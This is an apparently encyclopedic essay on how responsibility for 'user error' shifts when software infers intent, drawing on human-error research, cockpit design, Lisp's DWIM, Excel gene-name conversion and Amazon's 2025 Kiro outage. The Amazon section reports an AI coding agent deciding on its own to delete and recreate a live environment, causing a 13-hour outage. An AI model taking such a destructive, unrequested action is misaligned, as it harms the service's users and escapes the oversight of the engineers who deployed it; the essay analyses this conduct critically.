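# What counts as user error when software infers what the user wants

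## What user error meant when software followed commands

User error is a failure that people attribute to the person using a system rather than to the system or its maker. The label is still in use, and Amazon has applied it to an outage of its cloud service. For most of the history of computing, a bad result counted as user error if the program had no bug and did what the user's command specified. This test suits a literal system, which carries out the exact command it receives, whatever the user had in mind. It is less suited to an intent-inferring system, which works out a goal from the user's words or behaviour and chooses some of the steps itself. An AI agent goes furthest, since it plans several steps and acts through tools such as files, web pages or payments.

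Typing "delete the old drafts" at a Unix-style command line produces only an error message. The person first has to turn the request into a command, which means deciding which folder to use, which files count as drafts and how old is old. If the drafts have their year in the file name and the person decides to delete those from 2024, the command is `rm draft-2024*`, where `rm` removes files and the asterisk stands for any ending. The person may accidentally type a space before the asterisk, which makes the command apply to a file named "draft-2024" and to every non-hidden file in the folder, including the finished report. Or the person may type the command correctly and learn a week later that one of the 2024 drafts held the only copy of a chapter. In both cases the software worked as its manual describes.

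When an AI agent with access to the person's files gets the same four words, it has to make the decisions that the person made before. It might take "old" to mean untouched for ninety days, when the person meant replaced by a later version, and so delete a chapter the person had put aside for the summer. It might count an unsigned contract as a draft because the word appears in the file name. It might unlock a locked file to finish the job. The person typed nothing wrong, but it is harder to say whether they did anything else wrong. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from research on human error that is older than any AI agent.

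### Slips and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason developed the standard division of errors into slips and mistakes. A slip happens when someone has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, while a mistake is a wrong intention or plan, even if every action that follows from it is flawless. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) worked from about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and did not count decision-making errors as slips.

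The stray space is a slip. So is deleting a file while in the wrong directory, an example from Abowd's (2007) teaching slides. The person knows which file to delete but issues the right command in the wrong place. *Human Error*, course material from the University of Alberta, gives a similar example of a mistake, in which someone chooses the wrong version of a file to delete and the command removes exactly that version.

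Slips are easier to notice than mistakes. As Norman explains in *The Design of Everyday Things*, a person can usually spot a slip by comparing the action with the intended one, provided the system shows the result. A mistake is much harder to spot because each step agrees with the wrong plan, and monitoring the steps carefully can even add confidence. Experts slip more than novices do because practised people act without paying attention, while novices tend towards mistakes. It is therefore odd to tell someone who has slipped "You should have known better", since they already knew the right thing to do.

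Some slips also look partly like the fault of the software's design. Norman described an experimental text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A person who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. Norman classified this as a mode error, a kind of slip in which the action would have been right in another mode, but the editor's design also allowed an ordinary English word to erase a document.

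### Pilot error and the cockpit

Military psychologists had run into the same difficulty during the Second World War. In 1943 the US Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, why crews of P-47, B-17 and B-25 aircraft so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels lowered for landing. Roscoe (1997) recounts in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were in most cases identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. He also noticed that on the C-47 transport, where the controls sat apart and worked differently, copilots never pulled up the wheels after landing. As a wartime fix, technicians put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control. Crews of the modified planes stopped making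 the error.

C-47 crews did the same job with a different layout and did not make the error, which makes carelessness an unlikely main cause. The evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests, because Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from recollection, and gives no accident counts.

*How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes a 1947 study in which Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at Wright Field after the war, systematically collected 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. Fitts and Jones noted that engineers customarily answered for equipment failures, while those in charge of selection, training and operations answered for pilots' errors. They started instead from the proposition that many accidents "result directly from the manner in which equipment is designed" and from where it sits in the cockpit. Nearly all pilots, whatever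 their experience or skill, reported that they sometimes made errors with the controls. An undated newspaper story headlined *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that half of the errors involved operating the wrong control, and that confusing flaps and wheels alone accounted for one error in eight.

In a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. They asked pilots to describe, anonymously and in detail, an error they had made or seen someone else make. The most common single error, at 13 percent of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, typically on a dial where the pilot had to combine the positions of several pointers. In another 17 percent, the pilot read an indication backwards, such as the direction in which the aircraft was banking,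 so the correction made matters worse. Pilots at every level of experience made errors, and Fitts and Jones expected proper design to eliminate most of them, though only after a great deal of research. Because they collected only remembered errors, their study could not show how often pilots read the same dials correctly.

Chapanis later found that 13 percent of the calls telephone operators keyed by hand contained a wrong digit, according to *Alphonse Chapanis*, a biographical article from the Association for Psychological Science. The operators' keypad had two rows of five keys. He tested six other arrangements and found a better one, a three-by-three block with the zero off to the side.

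Sometimes no single design is at fault. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a Pan American airliner taxiing after a routine landing at Shannon, in Ireland. The pilot ordered "Flaps up," and the copilot, who had flown many hours in DC-4s, reached for the lever beside the seat, which moves the flaps in a DC-4. This aircraft was a Constellation, where the lever in that place raises the wheels, and the plane dropped seven feet onto the runway. The copilot had understood the order, and the lever worked as designed. Each cockpit layout might have been sensible on its own, but the difference between them was dangerous, and neither manufacturer could have removed it without the other.

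Cockpit findings carry over partly to computers. The 1989 conference paper *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* applied adapted versions of the 1947 questions to driving and operating computers. Errors with controls were very similar for cars and computers, but the categories for misread instruments transferred less well.

### Norman's case against blaming the user

Norman turned these findings into a general argument. *The Design of Everyday Things* cites estimates that human error causes between 75 and 95 percent of industrial accidents. Norman writes that he would believe people were at fault if the figure were 1 to 5 percent, but that when it is so high, something else must be wrong. He blames the design: "If the system lets you make the error, it is badly designed."

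The percentage supports Norman's case less than he suggests. Some human act precedes almost any accident in a place where people work, so we would expect a high share even with well-designed equipment. His better argument compares people with components. In an essay on computer systems, he discusses Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988. A ground controller had omitted one letter from a series of commands, and the garbled code triggered a test sequence meant only for checks on the ground. Norman argues that if electrical noise had corrupted the same message, everyone would have blamed the designers for leaving out standard error-detecting codes. Human error is at least as predictable as noise, so designers should plan for it too. The controller, who had tracked down the fault himself, lost his role in the later operation of the spacecraft, and the magazine report that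 Norman quotes never mentioned the people who designed the command language.

Norman also objects that investigations often stop once they find that a person erred, whereas engineers ask why a broken part failed. He once reviewed accidents in which high-voltage lines had electrocuted workers at a power company. Every investigating committee had found the workers at fault, and the survivors agreed. He suggested simple changes of procedure that would have prevented most of the accidents. Several years later, a friend at the company told him that it had changed nothing and people were still getting hurt. A user's admission of fault is therefore poor evidence about what would prevent the next accident.

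Norman recommends that designers test whether a command makes sense before the machine acts on it, let people undo what they have done, and make irreversible actions harder to take. In the case of the drafts, a wastebasket would let the user recover the files, and a warning that the command covers every file in the folder could prevent the deletion. His last recommendation goes further, which is to treat what the user does as an approximation of what the user wants. He was writing in 2013, when he thought machines were not intelligent enough to determine what people meant.

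### The case for holding the user responsible

The opposing view is that people who use a powerful tool are responsible for learning it. Wartime flying supplies evidence for this view too. Bohn (2013) says that what he calls Standard Procedure Flying, a regime of checklists and tables of correct settings, was a major influence in reducing accidents at a time when aircraft were growing more complex and huge numbers of pilots were new. The newspaper article *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* reports that Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the US Civil Aeronautics Board, said cockpits needed to be standardised and pilots needed more training. Roscoe, an engineering psychologist, thought that design could bring the largest and most abrupt gains, but that managers could improve selection and training more readily.

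Users also know things that no designer can, such as which draft holds the only copy of a chapter. Norman concedes that people deliberately disable safeguards that get in their way. If a delete command asked for confirmation five hundred times, users would soon learn to answer yes without looking. Norman also excludes deliberate violations, where someone knowingly breaks a rule and takes the risk, from his account of error, so his argument doesn't excuse a person who skips a safeguard on purpose.

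Still, the success of checklists is better evidence about air forces than about individual users. An air force selects its pilots, trains them and writes their procedures, but nobody does this for someone clearing out a folder at home. Practice doesn't eliminate slips either. James Reason writes in *The Human Contribution* that the situation matters at least as much as psychology in triggering an error, and that situations are easier to change than human cognition. The duty of competence is strongest where the user is a trained professional, or where only the user could have known what was at stake.

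### What inference adds

With a literal system, these arguments at least start from agreed facts. The user decides what to do and issues a command with a documented meaning, and the program executes it. If the program departs from the manual, it has a bug, and the maker is at fault. If it follows the manual, the command did not serve the user's purpose, and the remaining dispute is whether the design made the error more likely. That dispute can be bitter, as the cockpit cases show, but nobody has to argue about what the software inferred, because the command is visible on the screen, stray space included.

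Software that infers intent interprets a request before acting on it. No manual defines exactly what "Delete the old drafts" will do, and the same words can lead to different deletions in different folders. Judging user error therefore requires asking whether the system's interpretation was reasonable and whether the user could see it before it took effect.

The older definitions begin to fit poorly when an agent deletes the wrong draft. Norman's 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as any case in which the user's intention was right but the outcome did not match it. Read literally, that makes the deletion the user's slip, even though the user did exactly what they meant to do. The deletion looks more like a mistake, meaning a wrong goal competently pursued, except that the wrong goal arose in the software. It is also as hard to detect as any human mistake,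 because a log of orderly deletions, each consistent with the ninety-day rule, looks like a job well done.

Inference also removes errors. A person who asks in plain words cannot misplace a space in a command, and a system that infers some of the purpose can stop before it deletes the finished report. Norman pointed to conversation as the model, because friends treat each other's misstatements as approximations and ask when they cannot understand. Software puts the drafts at risk when it treats a request as an approximation but does not ask when it cannot understand.

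### Four labels for what went wrong

"Slip" and "mistake" describe what a person does. This reference adds four labels of its own, which are not standard terms, to describe the system's part as well and to separate things that "user error" combines.

An *instruction error* is a wrong, ambiguous or incomplete request from the user. For example, the user says "drafts" but means old notes, or keeps drafts in two folders and doesn't say which one they mean. At a command line, the stray space is also an instruction error.

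An *interpretation error* occurs when the system chooses a goal or a means that the user did not intend. The ninety-day rule is a wrong goal, and unlocking the locked file is a wrong means. Interpretation errors will be hard to distinguish from instruction errors because almost every short request is incomplete. If incompleteness alone put the fault on the user, the system would almost never be wrong. A fairer test is whether a competent human assistant, given the same words and the same folder, would have understood the request or asked about it. If so, the error is one of interpretation.

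A *permission error* is giving a system more access or freedom to act than the task needs. For example, an agent asked to clear out drafts needs only to open one folder and move files to the trash, but it has access to the whole disk and a shared drive, and can delete files permanently. The user may have granted these permissions, the developer may have made them the default, or the deployer (the company or person who put the system into service) may have chosen them.

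A *checking error* is a failure to catch a wrong output or action that one had a fair chance to catch. For example, the agent lists twelve files to delete, including the missing chapter, and the person approves the list without reading it. If the list has four thousand names, or the agent deletes the files before reporting them, the person had no fair chance to catch the mistake and has made no checking error.

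Four problems can together cause the loss of one chapter: the person's request is vague, the agent has too much access, the agent interprets "old" in an odd way, and the person approves the result after only a glance.

### Some terms from product liability

None of these labels determines who pays. Product liability, the law on when makers and sellers are responsible for harm their products cause, has its own terms. A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably unsafe. Identical flap and wheel levers on every aircraft of a type might qualify, but a single lever fitted loosely at the factory would be a manufacturing fault. *Foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably expect, and may have to design for. A maker of AI agents, for example, can expect people to approve long lists without reading them.

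Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm even without proof that the maker was careless, though the injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. *Comparative fault* divides responsibility among the parties by percentage. A court might assign 30 percent to the person who approved the list and 70 percent to the company that built the agent. In many places the two rules can apply together, so a court that holds a maker strictly liable will still reduce the award by the user's share of the fault.

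## Early software that guessed: Xerox's DWIM and Excel's gene names

Decades before AI agents, some programs changed what users typed based on a guess about what they meant. One was DWIM, a feature that Warren Teitelman added to the programming language Lisp in 1970. Another is Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel, which turns the names of certain genes into dates. DWIM compared spellings and Excel looks for entries that look like dates, both without any understanding of the user's purpose. Both still made interpretation errors, and people have argued about who was to blame.

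### How DWIM matched a typo to a command

Teitelman wrote DWIM, short for "do what I mean", at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and brought it to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1972. In *History of Interlisp*, he traces the idea to a 1960 error message about his misspelling of the word DIMENSION in a program. He thought that if the computer could identify the word he meant, it should have accepted it and carried on. Years later, when he was using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled some letters, it struck him that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood his typing, even without knowing what his program was for.

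Lisp normally stopped with an error when it met the name of a function or variable that it did not recognise. Teitelman changed it so that the unknown name went to DWIM first. The chapter *DWIM* in the manual for Interlisp, as PARC's version of Lisp was called, explains the matching. DWIM went through a list of names that suited the context, such as functions the user had typed before, and scored each one against the unknown name:

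closeness = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

DWIM usually required a closeness of at least 70 percent. If someone typed VONS for the function CONS, three of the four letters matched, so the closeness was 75 percent and DWIM would probably make the correction. One wrong letter in a three-letter word gave 67 percent, which was too low. DWIM did not count a doubled letter, a missed shift key or, in most cases, two swapped letters, which are the errors touch typists make most. It also made no correction when two candidates tied. CONZ is as close to COND as it is to CONS, and both are real functions, so DWIM left that error for the user to fix.

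Interlisp started in a cautious mode, in which DWIM asked before it changed a user's program. Users could switch to a trusting mode, in which it made most changes without asking. When a user typed a command for immediate execution, DWIM made most corrections without asking in either mode, but it printed them. Someone who typed PRETTYPRNT saw "=PRETTYPRINT" on the next line, and then the result. When DWIM did ask, it waited a set number of seconds before taking the default answer, which was usually yes. Teitelman recalls that users often started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it complete, with several corrections made.

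An earlier edition of the manual chapter, *Automatic Error Correction*, draws on experience with about fifty users and argues that "no harm is done" when DWIM guesses wrongly, because the command had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could interrupt the computation, undo DWIM's change and make the right correction by hand. The one exception, given in a footnote, is that a wrong correction might start a destructive computation and lose information before the user could stop it, though this had not happened yet.

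### The command that deleted everything

The best-known story about DWIM is about that exception. According to the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to PARC's command interpreter, the program that carried out typed commands such as deleting files. PARC's text editor named backup copies by adding a dollar sign to the original file name. One day a programmer who wanted to free disk space typed `delete *$` to delete every file whose name ended in a dollar sign. There were no backup files, so the interpreter reported that it had found no `*$` and was assuming he meant `delete *`. It then began to delete every file on the disk.

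The programmer managed to stop it after losing about half a dozen files. He said later that he had been tempted to tie Teitelman to a chair in front of his own workstation and type `delete *$` twice. (The first command would have removed any backup files, and the second would then have found none.)

The evidence for the story is thin. The entry gives no date and doesn't name the programmer. The 1983 book version of the Jargon File has an entry on DWIM without the story, with only the remark that when DWIM doesn't work, "anything can happen". The 28 November version of the Jargon File (1990) lacks the story too, so someone added it at least eighteen years after Teitelman arrived at PARC. Teitelman's own history doesn't mention it. Retellings add no evidence. For example, Corderoy (2020), in *V9 shell*, a Unix history mailing list discussion, only quotes the Jargon File.

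Still, something like the deletion may well have happened, although the exact message and the number of files deserve little trust. The manual's footnote shows that Teitelman's group had foreseen this kind of accident, and the assurance that none had happened covered Interlisp, not the command interpreter. According to the Jargon File, Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and it often garbled other people's, so some of them said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

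If the story is accurate, the programmer made no instruction error. He typed the right command for removing backup files, and a literal system would have deleted nothing because there were no backup files. DWIM made an interpretation error when it treated an empty result as a typing mistake. A function name that does not exist is almost certainly a typo, but a search for backup files can correctly find none. A competent human assistant would have reported the empty result and stopped.

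The incident also involved a permission error by Teitelman, who let the feature act on a guess even when the command destroyed files. The programmer made no checking error, since he read the message and interrupted the deletion. If he had stepped away, he might have lost the whole disk, but it would be harsh to blame him for not watching a command that should have done nothing.

### How Excel turns genes into dates

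Excel makes this kind of guess when someone types into a cell, pastes data or opens a text file. It converts entries that look like dates into dates. This saves time for a person entering invoices, but geneticists refer to genes by short symbols, and some of these look like dates. Excel turns SEPT2, short for Septin 2, into 2-Sep, and MARCH1, whose full name begins "Membrane-Associated Ring Finger", into 1-Mar.

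The conversion changes the cell's contents as well as its appearance. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. When it converts SEPT2 to 2 September 2006, it replaces the text with the number 38962. A user who notices the date and changes the cell's format to text gets that number instead of the gene name.

Bioinformaticians described the problem in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta screened 35,175 Excel files published alongside papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their scripts treated a column as a gene list if at least five of its first twenty rows held gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and numbers in scientific notation. The researchers opened every suspect file to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 percent) had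 at least one converted name. Those papers contained 23,861 converted names, an average of 34 each. In *BMC Bioinformatics* itself, 13.8 percent of papers with gene lists had errors.

Because the 2016 paper had received a good deal of attention, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected to find fewer errors after it. For *Gene name errors* (2021), they screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of research papers, and again checked the suspect files by hand. Of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, 3,436 (30.9 percent) had errors. The rate was 30.1 percent in 2014 and 31.4 percent in 2020, so the attention made no visible difference.

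The rise from 19.6 to 30.9 percent does not show that the problem was getting worse. The later survey covered many more journals, and its script also searched for five-digit numbers, which accounted for about 16 percent of the affected files in a subset the researchers examined. Both surveys probably undercount affected files because their scripts missed gene lists that run across a row.

Researchers often reuse the data files published with a paper, and a gene whose name has become a date will drop out of their analysis unless they notice it. Some scientists have argued that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. That may be true of the original paper, because the team might have analyzed the data before putting it in a spreadsheet.

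### Geneticists changed the names first

In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, announced that it would change symbols that Excel converted to dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Microsoft did not give Excel users a setting to turn off the conversion until 2023.

Renaming genes solves only part of the problem. Abeysooriya and colleagues imported all of the Ensembl database's gene names for animals, plants, fungi and protists into Excel, which converted 1,544 of them. They also found conversions that seemed to depend on the language of the user's computer. The gene AGO2 had become 2 August in a few files, probably because the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese words for August start with "ago". TAMM41 had apparently become "Jan-41" because January is *tammikuu* in Finnish. A naming committee that checks only English month names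 could easily miss such cases, and two colleagues whose computers use different languages could open the same file and see different gene names.

Old symbols also remain in use for years. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool that repairs the names, examined files that eleven journals published in June 2022. Of the 81 files with gene symbols, 28 still contained dates.

### Are the researchers to blame?

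Researchers can prevent Excel from converting gene symbols to dates by formatting the cells as plain text before typing or pasting, or by using an import tool to set each column's type when they open a text file. They can also check for errors by sorting the gene column, which brings any dates to the top. They are trained professionals, and the problem has been in the literature since 2004. Abeysooriya and colleagues assign some of the blame to researchers, especially senior authors, but note that spreadsheets were designed for light data entry, not for tables with thousands of rows. Ziemann and colleagues found several files with dates in the first few lines, where anyone who opened the file could have seen them. Missing those dates was a checking error by the researchers and arguably by the journals.

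Formatting the column as text beforehand only helps people who already expect the problem. Excel converts entries without notice, and a table of twenty thousand genes may contain only a few dozen dates. A researcher who formats the column as text after the conversion makes the errors harder to recognise.

Users' knowledge of the software can also go out of date. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone, while users of LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, could not turn off its automatic date conversion. By 2021 Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse, so someone who had moved to Google Sheets to avoid the problem would have run into it again.

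Ziemann and colleagues concluded that the errors "should be easy to avoid" if researchers, reviewers, editors and database curators stayed vigilant. The later survey is strong evidence against relying on vigilance. Among papers with Excel gene lists, the error rate was 44 percent in *Nature* and 53 percent in *Cell*, perhaps because papers in those journals have more and longer lists. Carelessness is a poor explanation for an error that so many trained people make, as it was for the wartime crews who retracted their wheels instead of their flaps. Like the C-47's separate levers, LibreOffice's change of behaviour shows that a different design could prevent the error.

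When Excel converts SEPT2 in a column of gene symbols, it makes an interpretation error. The user who typed it made no instruction error, because a human assistant would see from the neighbouring cells that it was a gene. Microsoft made Excel's error more harmful by letting the program rewrite data without confirmation, even when the user had only asked it to open a file. The researchers' checking errors let the damage reach publication but did not cause it.

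### Visible, reversible and optional guesses

Software that infers what people mean will sometimes be wrong. How much of the resulting harm is fairly the user's fault depends partly on whether the program shows its guess, whether the user can undo it, and whether the user can turn the guessing off.

Interlisp users could see most of DWIM's corrections. An Excel user can see "2-Sep" in a cell, but nothing shows that Excel changed it. Programmers disagree about how much notice is enough. The command interpreter, or shell, in an early version of Unix corrected misspelled directory names. A user who asked for `/usr/blot` ended up in `/usr/blit`, and the shell printed the new location. McIlroy, who had edited the manual for that version without knowing about the feature, objected in *V9 shell* (2020) that "silent correction is a terrible idea". Arnold (2020) replied in *V9 shell* that the correction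 was not silent, though users did have to pay attention.

The timing of the notice matters more than whether there is one. *Spelling correction*, a page from the manual of another Unix shell, describes an optional setting that makes the shell respond to `lz /usr/bin` by prompting the user with the corrected command, `ls /usr/bin`. A user who accepts a wrong correction at that prompt has had a fair chance to catch it. The programmer at PARC got his notice as the deletion began, so at best he could limit the damage.

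Users need to be able to undo a guess because they often notice errors late. Interlisp kept a history of what the user had done, and Teitelman notes that users could reverse one operation without disturbing the later ones. A wrong correction was therefore easy to reverse unless it destroyed files. The same problem arises with AI agents that deleted more than the user asked. An action can also be easy to undo at first but become dangerous a moment later. Corderoy quotes another member of the Unix mailing list, who described a user trying to switch to a directory they want to empty. A correction takes them to a similarly named one instead, and they then type the command that deletes everything there.

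Excel's conversion can be impossible to reverse from the cell alone. MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, but Excel turns both into 1-Mar. The *Gene Updater* tool repaired 79 percent of the affected files and failed on those where a date could stand for either gene and no other column identified it. Ziemann and colleagues found that 166 of 987 files with errors held no other information that could identify the original names. Even a careful reader cannot correct such files without contacting the authors.

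Users who can turn the guessing off can have a literal system again, and they bear more of the responsibility for typing errors. Interlisp users could turn DWIM off with a single command. Excel users could not turn off date conversion until 2023, so before then the choice to convert was Microsoft's alone. Leaving such a feature on is the user's choice only if the user knows that the program is guessing. Turning it off also protects only the person who does so. If a researcher turns off conversion and sends a gene list as a text file to a co-author, the co-author's copy of Excel may still convert the names when it opens the file.

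## The Amazon outage that the company called user error

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after Amazon engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to it. Amazon had launched Kiro in July 2025, and both uses it internally and sells it to customers. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon replied that the cause was user error. Geneticists had no say in how Microsoft built Excel, but here Amazon had made the tool, put it into service and employed the users it blamed.

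### What employees said and what Amazon said

The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes, and Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, software and settings on which a service runs. The outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

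Amazon responded on 20 February with a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, which attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was in a role, the AWS term for a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon adds that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

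In both accounts, engineers were using Kiro with overly broad permissions when a service failed. Nobody seems to dispute Amazon's description of the damage. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon says no customer asked about the interruption.

The accounts differ over Kiro's part. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. The claim therefore depends on the word of anonymous employees, though Amazon had an obvious reason to deny it if it was false, and denied another of the newspaper's claims outright.

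The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the two incidents involved Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon. Too little is public about the second event to say whose error it was.

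### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon's argument is stronger than it sounds. Cloud companies limit what each role can do because any engineer, script or AI agent using it may make a mistake. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt would have failed. Narrowing the role also protects against unpredictable mistakes by future tools, which correcting Kiro would not do.

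Some outside engineers made a similar point. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on the live systems that customers use without peer review, "AI or not". The Amazon engineers were also trained professionals who had some control over how the tool behaved. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS said that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it requests authorization before any of them.

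So there was a permission error, and it was probably the easiest error to prevent, but there may have been others. An agent and an engineer with the same broad permissions can do the same things to a system, but one may be much more likely to cause an outage. Suppose the agent tears down a live service once in a thousand tasks and the engineer does so once in a hundred thousand. If each carries out ten thousand tasks, the agent will cause about ten outages and the engineer will probably cause none. Amazon treats the two as equivalent because either could have caused an outage.

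The argument would also excuse an engineer who deleted the environment by hand to fix a minor fault. Managers would have asked the engineer why, and they would not have accepted the answer that anyone with the same permissions could have done it.

Whether Kiro made an interpretation error depends on what the engineers asked for. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders do not know how the request was worded. Deleting and recreating a cloud environment is an ordinary operation, because engineers often keep a written template from which software can rebuild it. On a test system it can be the quickest repair. If the engineers told Kiro to rebuild the environment, Kiro did as they asked and the mistake was in the instruction. If they told it to fix a problem, they presumably meant without taking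 the service offline for hours, and a competent human assistant would have known that or asked. The employees' account, in which Kiro chose what to do, fits the second possibility better. On that account, the engineers made a permission error and Kiro made an interpretation error, and the outage would not have happened without both.

Amazon's explanation is also incomplete, because a role's permissions and the request for authorization are separate controls. A broad role explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody stopped it first. An engineer may have approved it, which would be a checking error if the request made the consequences clear. Or someone may have set Kiro to act without asking, which would be a second permission error. The senior employee's remark about a lack of human intervention suggests the latter.

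When a far larger AWS failure disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo for 15 hours in October 2025, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. As far as anyone has reported, Kiro had no bug in December, so by the old test for literal systems the user was to blame.

Amazon gave the same explanation in March 2026, after several outages of its retail website. In a second correction of the Financial Times, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Yet the company also says that an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", which seems related to AI. The engineer made a checking error only if there was a fair way to tell that the wiki page was out of date. Fortune, citing CNBC, reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes"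 as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

### Weaknesses built in before the accident

James Reason, one of the psychologists behind the division into slips and mistakes, also divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, usually just before the accident. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures introduced earlier, and it can go unnoticed for years until an active failure exposes it. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He argued that dealing with active failures one at a time would not prevent new ones while the latent conditions remained.

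At AWS, the broad role and the missing peer review were latent conditions. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require peer review until after the incidents. On most days neither weakness would have mattered, because most changes were presumably sound. When Kiro chose to delete, the role allowed it and no rule required a second person to review the deletion first.

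This analysis supports Amazon's claim that access was the problem, but it makes "user" an odd word for whoever was responsible. An employee with "broader permissions than expected" may not have granted those permissions or known how broad they were. An engineer can ask a colleague to review a change, but only managers can require a review for access to production. Amazon could have introduced that requirement just as easily before December.

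Managers may have contributed in another way. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI coding tools weekly and was tracking adoption closely. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers at some companies, though not AWS specifically, are under pressure to deliver faster and "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude". No one has shown that the adoption goal or pressure to deliver faster affected the engineers in December. There is better evidence that Amazon lacked adequate rules for its new tools, although it comes from the retail business. A briefing note for the March meeting, which OSNews quotes from the Financial Times, listed contributing factors that included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

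### Error as a judgement after the fact

David Woods and colleagues, who study how people work with complex technology, argue in *Behind Human Error* that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know how things turned out. Investigators start from the bad outcome and work backwards until they reach a point where someone could have acted differently. The right choice looks obvious to them because they know what followed. An accident has several necessary conditions, and stopping at one of them is partly a social choice.

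If Kiro had rebuilt the AWS environment in five minutes and fixed the fault, the engineer's broad permissions would have looked like a sensible way to let them get on with the job, and the lack of mandatory review would have looked like trust in an experienced team. Nobody would have reported a user error. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that nobody checked the permissions against expectations until something went wrong.

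Hindsight affects Amazon's critics too. The senior employee called the outages foreseeable after they had happened, and Amazon's later decision to require peer review does not prove that it was careless not to require it earlier. "AI error" would be as much a judgement after the fact as "user error". But there had been a public warning five months before the AWS outage. In July 2025, according to TechTarget, a coding agent from another company, Replit, went badly wrong for an early customer. Amazon built and sold such agents itself, so it had reason to consider what one might do with an operator's permissions.

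Woods and colleagues' argument allows blame but requires asking what people knew at the time. An engineer who left Kiro unattended on a live service took an avoidable risk if they knew that the role permitted deletion, but not if they reasonably believed that it would block anything drastic, even though the outage was the same. Amazon has not published enough to show which was the case.

### The nearest human as a crumple zone

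Such an engineer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had only limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human operator absorbs the damage and the technology is protected. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding the plant, although it had given them misleading information.

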